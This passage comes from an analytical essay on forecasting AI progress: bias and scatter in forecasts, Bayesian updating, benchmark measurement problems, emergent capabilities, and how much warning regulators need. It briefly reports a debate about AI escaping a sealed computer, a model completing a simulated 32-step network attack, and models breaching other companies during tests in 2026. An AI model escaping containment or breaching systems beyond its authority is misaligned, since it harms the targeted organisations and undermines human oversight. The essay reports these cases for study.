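Ana and Ben both had far more than one in ten results fall outside their 90% intervals, so counting misses alone doesn't show that they need different corrections. All of Ana's results were higher than she forecast, and by similar amounts. If her standard deviation was 5 percentage points, she should add 7 points to her next forecast. Ben's results fell on both sides of his forecasts, so adding 2 points to each forecast would hardly help. He should roughly double his standard deviation, from 5 points to between 10 and 11, which widens his 90% interval from about 8 points either side of the forecast to about 17.

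The average squared error measures how much each correction could achieve, because it is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + average squared distance from the average error

For Ana this is 2.24 = 1.96 + 0.28, so a shift would have removed 88% of her squared error. For Ben it is 3.76 = 0.16 + 3.60, so a shift would have removed 4% of his.

A consistent lean can also account for very little of a forecaster's error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) scored three language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. On average, all three gave events too high a probability, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. Their Brier scores (average squared error, where 0 is perfect) were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, against 0.084 for the Metaculus community. Subtracting each model's average overestimate from all its forecasts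 would lower its score by the square of that overestimate, which is at most 0.02, so the models would still be much worse than the community.

### Updating on an unknown average and an unknown spread

Five errors are too few for Ana or Ben to take these corrections at face value. A Bayesian, who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, would start with a view of her own average error and scatter, then combine it with the new errors. Suppose she begins by believing that her errors average 0 with a scatter of 1, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen k errors that fitted it. She then sees n new errors with an average of x, and S is the sum of their squared distances from x. With the standard formulas for normally distributed errors, her new estimates are:

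average error = n × x / (k + n)

variance = [k + S + x² × k × n / (k + n)] / (k + n)

The scatter is the square root of the variance. The table gives the results for Ana (x = 1.4, S = 1.38) and Ben (x = 0.4, S = 17.98).

| Strength of earlier belief (k) | Ana: shift | Ana: scatter | Ben: shift | Ben: scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 0.20 | 1.53 |
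| 20 | 0.28 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 1.24 |

When the earlier belief is weak, the corrections are close to the raw figures. With k = 5, Ana shifts her forecasts by half the raw amount, and Ben widens his range by 50% instead of doubling it.

The last term inside the brackets matters most for the argument about AI. It adds to the forecaster's estimate of the variance, and it grows as the average of the new errors gets further from the average she expected. Someone who is sure that her forecasts are unbiased has to explain Ana's errors by scatter rather than by a shift. If she is certain that her average error is 0 and holds her view of the scatter with a strength of 5, her estimate of the scatter rises to 1.27 and she does not move her forecasts. Two people can therefore look at the same five errors and disagree about whether AI progress is unpredictable, because they began with different opinions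 about whether the forecasts were biased.

The forecaster also has to allow for uncertainty in the corrections themselves. With k = 5, Ana's 95% interval for her next error runs from −1.8 to 3.2, and Ben's from −3.4 to 3.8. Both originally allowed about 2.0 on either side. Ana's interval has moved up and widened, even though her five errors were close together, because she is still unsure how large her bias is.

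### When five errors are really one

These formulas assume that the errors are independent. Forecasts about AI often share a cause, so one new training method may push up the results on five benchmarks at once. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, then n errors give as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.65, Ana's five errors are worth about 1.4.

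Shared causes can also look like bias. When one event pushes several results in the same direction, the errors cluster away from zero. If Ana's true scatter is 1 and the correlation between her errors is 0.65, the expected scatter within a group of five is the square root of 0.35, or about 0.6, which is what she observed. An unbiased forecaster would see an average at least 1.4 away from zero in about one in 570 groups of five if the errors were independent, but in about one in ten with this correlation. Ana may have had one piece of bad luck that affected five forecasts, and if she adds 1.4 to all her future forecasts, the next shared shock could make them too high.

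Minerva was a shared cause of this kind in the record of AI forecasts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an attempt to forecast AI milestones, found a similar dependence in the data that forecasters use, where the repeated observations came largely from a few sources.

Even a real lean may be hard to correct at the time. Professional forecasts of interest rates and the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of US economic growth have shown the same kind of fault. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) report that professional forecasts are biased, that one error helps to predict the next, and that revisions predict errors. They show that Bayesian forecasters would produce these patterns if they did not know the process behind the data and had to learn its slow-moving features. In a 2022 presentation of the work, they quote the economist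 Cieslak's warning that a statistical relationship known in hindsight would have been much harder to find at the time. Similarly, Ana may not have been able to see her lean before her first error, even though she can see it after five.

### The dispute over steadily rising beliefs

Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, and some questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, may stay open for decades. In the meantime, people often judge a forecaster by how her probability has changed. If it rises year after year, her forecasts seem always a little too low, like Ana's, and critics tell her to "just update all the way", meaning she should jump at once to where the trend is heading.

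Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes a sharp version of this criticism from Yudkowsky, that a slightly better Bayesian spends her life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". The criticism is sometimes correct. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that the next generation of models will be extremely capable, and knows she would then raise her estimate to 30%. Even if she would drop to zero otherwise, her present estimate should be at least 0.8 × 30% = 24%. She has no reason to wait for the model before raising her estimate, because she already expects it and knows how she would respond. People who grow more worried each time a company releases the model they expected may be making this mistake.

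But a steadily rising probability can also be coherent, because conservation of expected evidence allows many small rises to be balanced by a rare large fall. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a reply to these critics, gives an example. Someone believes that either AI will cause an apocalypse or, at an unpredictable time, a researcher will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each month without a solution slightly raises their probability of apocalypse, and a proven solution would cut it to almost zero.

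Suppose a forecaster's estimate is 30%, and each month there is a 2% chance that someone finds a solution and her estimate falls to zero. In the other 98% of cases it must rise to 30% / 0.98, or about 30.6%, for the average to stay at 30%. After two years without a solution, it will be about 49%. She has a 62% chance of going two years without a downward revision. An observer who saw 24 small rises in a row might mistakenly tell her to jump to 100%.

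Lewis argues that this kind of asymmetry is common. When asked whether a head of state will die before a given date, a forecaster lowers her estimate a little each week the leader survives. The asymmetry can also arise without a deadline. In January 2022, Lewis would have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also think that the next piece of news will probably favour him. Good news might raise the estimate to 63%, and bad news, being more surprising, might lower it to 54%. The expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. Lewis concludes that a run of revisions in one direction is an unreliable sign of irrationality.

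A commenter on the reply to the critics describes a mistake that calls for a correction in the other direction. Several people may learn of the same evidence at different times and announce, one after another, that they now believe something. Each announcement is a reason for a listener to update a little, but if she treats them all as separate evidence, she will update too far. The commenter advises her to undo some of her updating. Extending the trend instead would take her even further from the estimate the evidence supports.

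A forecaster who updates too slowly, one who counts evidence twice and one who reasons correctly can all produce the same rising estimates. As the reply points out, people rarely publish the full reasoning behind their estimates, and others rarely read it when they do. Lewis proposes checking calibration across many questions instead. A slow forecaster's first estimates may be well calibrated, but her later ones will become steadily more underconfident, so that events she gives an 80% chance happen more than 80% of the time.

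Lewis also warns against crediting a forecaster because the crowd keeps moving towards her position. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% on each of ten questions and one forecaster gives 99% on all of them. If nine of the events happen, she will seem to have been ahead of the crowd on those nine, but her Brier score will be worse, at 0.196 against 0.180 on Lewis's version of the scale. Someone who always gave the highest forecast of AI progress could build a reputation in the same way.

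### How much a belief should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that requires no knowledge of the evidence a person has seen. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". This is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. For a coherent forecaster, over any period,

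expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, become more certain. When her probability moves from p to q, the movement, (p − q)², minus the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − q(1 − q), equals (2p − 1)(p − q). If she is coherent, q equals p on average, so this difference averages zero.

Total movement up to the day the answer is known must therefore average p(1 − p) at the starting value of p, however the evidence arrives. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses this to estimate how often someone should revise her probability of an AI catastrophe. If she starts at 50% and moves in steps of one percentage point, each step contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, so she needs about 2,500 steps on average to reach 0.25. Spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week. A commenter, Lawrence,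 described a case where the forecaster's only evidence over the ten years is whether the catastrophe has happened yet. In that case her estimate changes by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and almost all of the movement comes in one jump. The two later agreed that both patterns are coherent and that the right frequency depends on how evidence arrives.

Critics would call a forecaster's beliefs predictable if the probability went from 10% to 20%, then 35%, then 50%. Under the test, the movement is 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.055. Meanwhile p(1 − p) rose from 0.09 to 0.25, an increase of 0.16, whereas a coherent forecaster would expect it to fall by as much as the movement. The gap is 0.055 + 0.16 = 0.215, so these beliefs appear to fail the test.

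One stream proves very little, however. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election only if he avoids a gaffe for three weeks, with an even chance of a gaffe each week. A rational observer puts his chance of winning at 1/8 to begin with, 1/4 after one clean week and 1/2 after two. The gap for this stream is 0.219, slightly larger than for the suspicious one, and it occurs in a quarter of cases. The cases where he makes a gaffe and the estimate falls to zero offset it.

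A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. A coherent forecaster's chance of ever reaching x times her current probability is at most 1 in x, so someone at 10% has up to a 20% chance of reaching 50% at some point. Making that move is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. Moving from 1% to 50% would be much stronger evidence, because a coherent forecaster has at most a 2% chance of doing so.

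Augenblick and Rabin reject a single stream only when its movement is very large. For a starting belief of 10%, they calculate that total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 1.64, about thirty times the 0.055 in the example. To use the test properly, a researcher collects many streams and checks whether their average gap differs from zero. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sets out the same procedure. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual statistical approximation. Reaching that total would take about 55 independent streams like the one in the example.

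The movement test is also poorly suited to detecting steady drift. It detects a tendency to return to 50%, so a stream that climbs from 10% to 50% shows too much movement, while one that climbs from 60% to 90% in equal steps shows too little. The two could cancel when averaged. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster started at 60% when the correct figure was 50%. With 100 streams, the movement test detected this error 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate, while a simple test of the average change detected it 52% of the time.

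Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. This suggests that ordinary forecasters react too much, not too little as critics of slow updating claim. Random noise in the reported probabilities would also produce excess movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole effect. Noise may be a bigger problem elsewhere. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, warns that noisy reports can make a rational agent appear to overreact.

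### Errors that lean and scatter

The errors in benchmark forecasts lean one way and also vary widely, so the record resembles neither Ana's nor Ben's. On the four percentage-scored benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison, the average error was about 6.5 points and the standard deviation was about 12. Shifting all four forecasts by the best-fitting amount would have removed only 28% of the squared error, reducing the typical error from about 12 points to 10.5. With only four results, an average of 6.5 is about one standard error from zero, so chance could easily produce it. On this evidence alone, the case for a wider range is stronger than for a shift.

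Some of the scatter may be bias that differs between subjects. Suppose Ben's three positive errors were about benchmarks and his two negative ones about computing power, the pattern Prieto found in the Metaculus tournament. The benchmark errors average 1.9 and the computing errors −1.85. If Ben shifts his forecasts separately for each subject, the remaining scatter is about 0.6, the same as Ana's, and he no longer needs a wider range. But it is easy to find categories that reduce the scatter of five errors after seeing them. Ben should choose his categories in advance and test them on new forecasts before he narrows his ranges.

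A reader with a mixed record should therefore make both corrections, moving the centre of the forecast by less than the average past error and widening the range. Each kind of quantity should be corrected separately. The effect on dates can be large. For example, a forecaster might expect some capability in 2040, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5 years. The table shows how her forecast changes if she moves the date two years earlier, increases the standard deviation to 8 years, or does both.

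| Correction | Chance before 2032 | Chance after 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% |
| Earlier date only | 12% | 1% |
| Wider range only | 16% | 11% |
| Both | 23% | 7% |

Moving the expected date earlier and widening the range both make a very early arrival more likely, and in this example widening the range contributes more. The two corrections have opposite effects on the chance of a late arrival, which still becomes about three times as likely as before. Someone who reads a mixed record only as a sign that AI will come sooner would move the date earlier without widening the range, and would give too little probability to both very early and late arrivals.

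## Asking whether the forecasters, the measurements or the technology caused the misses

A forecaster who shifts or widens her forecasts assumes that whatever caused her past errors will persist. The missed forecasts of AI progress have three plausible causes. People may have forecast badly, the tests may have changed or misled them, or the technology may be hard for anyone to foresee. Only the last supports step 2 of the argument. Each explanation makes a prediction that evidence can contradict:

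- If the forecasters were at fault, a simple method such as extending the recent trend should beat them.
- If measurement was at fault, large errors should follow changes in a benchmark or in the way testers ran it.
- If the technology is hard to foresee, the best available method should fail too, even on tests that nobody changed.

A single miss can have more than one of these causes.

### People against a trend line

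The 2022 tournament gives some reason to blame the forecasters, because their median forecast was only as accurate as simply extending the trend. But trend lines would also have failed on several of the largest misses. Extending the trend in MATH scores published before Minerva would have given a forecast far below 50%. The rule that AI companies' revenue triples also gave far too low a figure for 2025, and the newest models exceeded both cyber trends that AISI had fitted.

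A single benchmark is a poor place to test extrapolation, because most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Many models have taken several of the benchmarks, so the fit can compare two models that never took the same test. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The fit uses no information about dates, yet the best available models improved at a fairly constant rate of about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45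 to 0.67.

Ho and colleagues then asked what the trend line would have predicted at the start of September 2024, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They attribute the error to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and account for every advance of the frontier after that point. They chose that starting date because it was the worst one for the method, but they reconstructed the forecast in 2025 rather than making it in advance.

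The result is evidence that the forecasters were not the only cause of the misses, because a method free of human pessimism erred in the same direction. It also limits how unpredictable the technology can be, since the error was small even at its largest.

The same reasoning models had a much larger effect on individual tests. Grey and Segerie note that the best reported score on FrontierMath went from 2% to 25% within months. The formula shows how a small error on the combined scale can become a large one on a benchmark. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. A forecaster who had extended the older rate for a year would have fallen about 0.34 units short, a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with a steepness of 4, that error would mean a score of about 80% where the forecaster expected 50%, which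 would look like a shock, but only about 7% where the forecaster expected 2%, which would pass unnoticed.

A change in pace is also hard to recognize as it happens. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change. If the pace doubled in one period out of ten and the method caught every case, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct. On the real data, the estimated speed-up was 1.95-fold, just under their twofold threshold for an alarm.

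Forecasters also missed developments that no benchmark tracks, and they may deserve more of the blame for these misses. A forum post, *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, describes forecasts that got a narrow measure right but ignored how the world would react. Many people who worried about AI risk had discussed at length whether a dangerous system could escape from a sealed computer. The writer had not foreseen that companies would connect early general-purpose systems to the internet for profit, which made much of that discussion irrelevant. A commenter replied that Sotala and Yampolskiy had already described the financial incentives for this in 2015. The writer admits that hindsight may make such misses look easier to avoid than they were, and thinks the public reaction to ChatGPT became foreseeable only at some point between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

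### Tests that change or run out

The most thorough case for blaming measurement is the 2026 audit *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Its author, Fabricio Costa, set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but concluded that the records could not support the forecast. He then examined the records up to 12 August 2026, which covered 62 selected systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 events, mostly model releases and benchmark results, and found three bottlenecks.

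The first is that the data on computing power and the data on capability rarely cover the same systems. Forecasters often assume that capability grows with the computing power used in training. Checking this requires both figures for each system, but only seven of the 62 had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Costa warns against treating these gaps as random, because they depend on what companies choose to disclose.

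New versions of a benchmark may also stretch the scale. Costa compared seven systems on METR's original time-horizon tests and on version 1.1. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. He also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Depending on how he transformed the scores, the new test either shifted the results by a constant amount or changed their spacing. With so few systems, these comparisons could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would require running 23 to 31 systems on both versions.

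The last bottleneck is dependence on a few sources. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements. Costa calculates that this uneven mix is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks happen to favour AI systems, all 52 may share that error.

Costa's sample is incomplete, and he points out that companies may hold much better data privately. He also did not test whether past forecast errors coincided with changes in the benchmarks. The audit therefore shows only that measurement could have caused misses.

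One of his figures does allow a rough check. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the update to version 1.1 raised estimates of progress sharply. METR's earlier figure was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, and the post puts the current rate at about tenfold. If Costa's figure of 1.2 holds, the change of test alone would raise 3.3-fold growth to about 4.2-fold, or about 5.2-fold at the top of his interval. The rest of the increase most likely comes from looking only at recent models, which have improved faster. The new test therefore explains only a minority of the error of a forecaster who missed that acceleration.

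Tests can also run out of hard tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by recording how often it succeeds on more than a hundred software tasks, then fitting a curve that relates success to the time a skilled person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The method works only if the set contains enough tasks near that length. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

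The present tasks therefore cannot be used to score a forecast that some model will reach a 40-hour horizon. But the measurement ceiling cannot explain the horizon forecast that was wrong in 2026, which was for about three hours at 80% success. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, so someone could forecast the horizon correctly and still forecast poorly what AI does in a company.

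Even with a fixed set of tasks, scores depend on how testers run the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for one model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model receives tasks and takes actions, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of a long task. A forecast of 80% would have been about 17 points too high by the first score and 20 points too low by the second. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models, but a forecast that did not name the harness could be judged against either.

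Test results also depend on the computing budget. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model's performance on simulated attacks was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. The institute expects a larger budget would have improved performance further.

Measurement problems of this kind matter most for forecasts about the newest models, where tests are close to their limits. They do little to explain the miss on MATH in 2022, since the forecasters were predicting scores on an existing benchmark that did not change. They also don't explain why AI companies earned almost twice what people expected.

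### The dispute over sudden capabilities

The claim that the technology itself is hard to foresee gained much of its support from research on language models in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues contrasted the smooth decline of a model's overall error with abrupt gains in skills such as addition. Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that Wei's group listed 137 such abilities. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among its examples.

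In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily as developers build larger versions. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power.

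| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column will think that the model learned nothing for several generations and then suddenly learned arithmetic, which they could have predicted from the left-hand column. A pass mark also makes steady progress look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of an underlying score that grows smoothly with model size, while the benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The reported result goes from 0 to 1 at one size, although nothing abrupt happened inside the model. When Schaeffer's group rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the sharp jumps became gradual improvements.

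Partial credit is not always enough for a regulator, however, because some harms require a complete success. The AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in three of ten attempts. The average number of steps completed rose less abruptly, from 16 for the next best model to 22, so anyone tracking the average could have seen a full success approaching. But if three attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly better than the older model. The new model therefore improved mainly by sometimes completing the whole attack.

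Berti and colleagues dispute how much of the jumps Schaeffer's group explained away. The partial-credit measure counts how many tokens differ from the correct answer, so answering 2724 when the sum is 9724 counts as only one token off, although the answer is wrong by 7,000. On some of the published charts, accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% between one model and the next, and a logarithmic axis makes the rise look gentle. For a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, the jump remains even with partial credit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is closer to Schaeffer's view. It concludes that general capabilities rarely jump, and that measurement may explain many of the jumps on single tasks, most of which are smaller than 50 percentage points.

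Earlier studies usually trained one model of each size, so they could not separate the effect of size from luck. More recent experiments have trained the same model many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition problems of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that could do the longer sums and one of models that could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from one cluster to the other. The same experiment could show smooth or sudden improvement, depending on the starting point.

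The clusters also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar pattern when they partly reset a small language model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Some of the retrained models never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from random guessing. Much of this jump therefore came from learning the test's format, which is a weak stand-in for learning a dangerous skill.

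If the same is true of larger systems, even a perfect forecaster could not predict exactly when a skill will appear. Suppose she knows that a training run has a 10% chance of producing a certain skill at one size, 30% at the next, then 60% and 90%. If a company trains one model of each size, the chance that the skill first appears in the first model is 10%, in the second 27%, in the third 38% and in the fourth 23%. Her forecast has to cover several generations of models, even though she has made no mistake and the tests are sound.

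Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked when models learned simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A model acquired each skill abruptly, at a point that varied from run to run. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier words to attend to, and copying the learned attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump produced most of the skill. Larger models learned earlier on average, and on the repetition task all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes. Luck therefore matters most when a model is barely large enough to learn a skill. Frontier models are always barely large enough for some skills, but the models in these experiments were thousands of times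 smaller.

Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) tested two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 open models on twelve benchmarks. The study found that performance changed gradually with model size on every benchmark, though it did not always improve, and that beyond a certain size further gains became unpredictable. This fits the experiments with repeated training, since averaging over thousands of models would smooth out jumps in individual ones.

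The research of 2025 and 2026 therefore supports a narrower claim than Wei's. A single model can acquire a skill suddenly and partly by chance, while the probability of acquiring it and the average over many models change smoothly. Berti and colleagues favour the view of Krakauer and others that a jump in benchmark accuracy shows only that an observer was surprised, unless researchers also find a new mechanism inside the model.

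The dispute over whether skills grow smoothly with size doesn't explain most of the missed forecasts of AI progress, because it concerns models that developers enlarge while keeping the training method much the same. Minerva and the reasoning models of late 2024 owed their gains to new training methods. Even if every skill did grow smoothly, a forecaster would still have had to guess that someone would invent these methods, and when.

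### Steady totals and uncertain dates

Progress on the combined scale has stayed regular even as new methods arrived. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year to that score predicts about 166 by September 2026, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for that model. This prediction benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI's estimate of 15 points used data up to December 2025. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled after October 2025, which suggests that the steady pace may not last, although METR's estimate covers one company and the index tracks the best model from any company.

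Averaging explains part of this regularity. An unexpected success on one benchmark and a disappointment on another partly cancel in the index, but a forecast for either benchmark alone is off by the full amount. The forecasts that failed were mostly about single events or quantities, such as the date of an Olympiad gold medal, the risk rating of one company's models, or revenue.

Governments and AI companies mostly need forecasts of the less predictable kind. A regulator who wants to know whether criminals can use a model to break into a hospital's network can't tell from an index of 167. She has to translate the index into a specific ability, which adds error. Ho and colleagues found that their scale predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in the horizons' logarithm. But because the horizon grows exponentially with capability, an error of 0.1 units on the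 scale changes the predicted horizon by about 45%. Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval allows only for uncertainty about the trend, not for a new training method or a change in the tests.

The index is still useful for deciding when to look for new dangers. If it rises by 15 points in a year, officials can expect some important new abilities even if they cannot predict which ones.

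### Whether AI is inherently hard to foresee

The misses support step 2 for some quantities. Neither people nor trend lines anticipated new training methods or the speed of cyber progress, and changes in the tests do not explain those failures. The experiments with repeated training also give a reason to expect irreducible uncertainty about when a particular skill will appear. But the record does not support step 2 for the general pace of progress over a year or so, which a straight line has predicted reasonably well since 2024.

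Forecasters also got better at predicting benchmark results between 2021 and 2025, which is hard to explain if their earlier misses were unavoidable. The record does not show that AI progress is inherently hard to predict, because the methods that failed may just have been poor. Some of the misses blamed on the technology may therefore be due to the forecasting methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

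A test designed in advance could separate the three explanations. Researchers would choose questions a year ahead and record forecasts from people, from a fixed rule that extends the trend, and from the best statistical model available. They would also fix the benchmark version, the harness and the token budget. When a new benchmark version replaced the old one, they would run the same models on both. Costa asks for much of this, including a scoring procedure that nobody can adjust after seeing the results.

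| Result a year later | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The trend rule and the statistical model have small errors, and people have large ones | The forecasters |
| Errors are large under the new test conditions but shrink when testers use the original ones | The measurements |
| All three methods have large errors under the original conditions, and only very wide ranges are well calibrated | The technology |

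The researchers would need several rounds of forecasting, including some in which no important new training method appeared. In a single year, one such method could make all three ways of forecasting look like failures.

Even a clear result in the last row could reflect the limits of current methods. The most direct evidence that a capability is unforeseeable would come from training the same large model many times and finding that it acquires the capability in only some runs. Zhao and colleagues did this with small models because, they explain, repeatedly training large ones is prohibitively expensive.

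## Finding what regulators, laboratories and safety researchers must know in advance

Step 3 of the argument is that governing AI requires foresight. How much foresight depends on what people must do before a dangerous capability arrives and how long that takes. A company that can install a safeguard in two weeks has little use for a forecast, but a legislature that needs four years to pass a law may need a good one.

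### Warning time and preparation time

The margin is the date a dangerous capability arrives minus the date adequate safeguards are ready. If people start preparing when they receive a warning,

margin = warning time − preparation time

where the warning time runs from the warning to the arrival of the capability. Suppose engineers need six months to build a filter that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks. If a forecast warns them ten months ahead, the filter is ready four months early. If they discover the capability only when they test the finished model, their warning time is zero and the filter is six months late.

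A late filter does little harm if the company keeps the model to itself for those six months. Nobody has to predict a capability if testers detect it when it appears, the developer can withhold the model, and the safeguard is ready before someone else offers the same capability. Competition limits how long a company can wait. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that only a few months often separate the leading American companies and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A response that takes weeks fits into those gaps, but one that takes two years must begin before the capability exists.

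Withholding a model also can't prevent harm inside the laboratory or during testing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that models breached other companies during developers' tests in 2026.

People can often start preparing without knowing when a capability will arrive. An engineer who thinks models may one day help someone make a pathogen can start work on a filter now. The date matters more when preparation is expensive, since few organisations will pay for a safeguard they may not need for fifteen years. The table lists each group's main decisions. Times given without a named case are rough estimates.

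| Group | Decision | What they must foresee | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Which models a law covers | Whether the chosen measure will keep tracking danger | Months to years to amend a law |
| Regulators | When duties begin | When harm will come, and when standards and inspectors will be ready | 18 months in Illinois after signing |
| Regulators | Whether to block a release | Little, if they can test the model first | Weeks, with legal powers and trained staff |
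| Laboratories | Which safeguards to build | What the next generations of models could do | About 8 to 20 months in two Anthropic cases |
| Laboratories | Whether to release a model | Little, if the tests are reliable | Weeks |
| Laboratories | When to start a training run | Whether safeguards will be ready when it ends | Anthropic's latest delay was at least six weeks |
| Safety researchers | Which problems to study | What kind of system will be dangerous | Years |
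| Safety researchers | Which tests to build | How capable models will be when the test is finished | Months |
| Safety researchers | How much work to leave to AI | When AI can do research that people can trust | Years |

### Regulators

Even if regulators could predict every test score, part of their difficulty would remain. David Collingridge observed in the early 1980s that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. Once the effects are clear, companies and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) applies this "Collingridge dilemma" to AI, whose social risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed it widely. It also describes a "pacing problem", in which laws take several years to pass, making it hard to keep up with innovation.

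The evidence dilemma, whether to act on thin evidence or wait for better, is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, warns that early action can entrench weak or badly aimed measures. If a government could withdraw any AI model overnight without any downside, Collingridge's dilemma would disappear, because late control would be as easy as early control. The evidence dilemma would remain, because a serious harm could still happen before officials had the evidence to justify a withdrawal.

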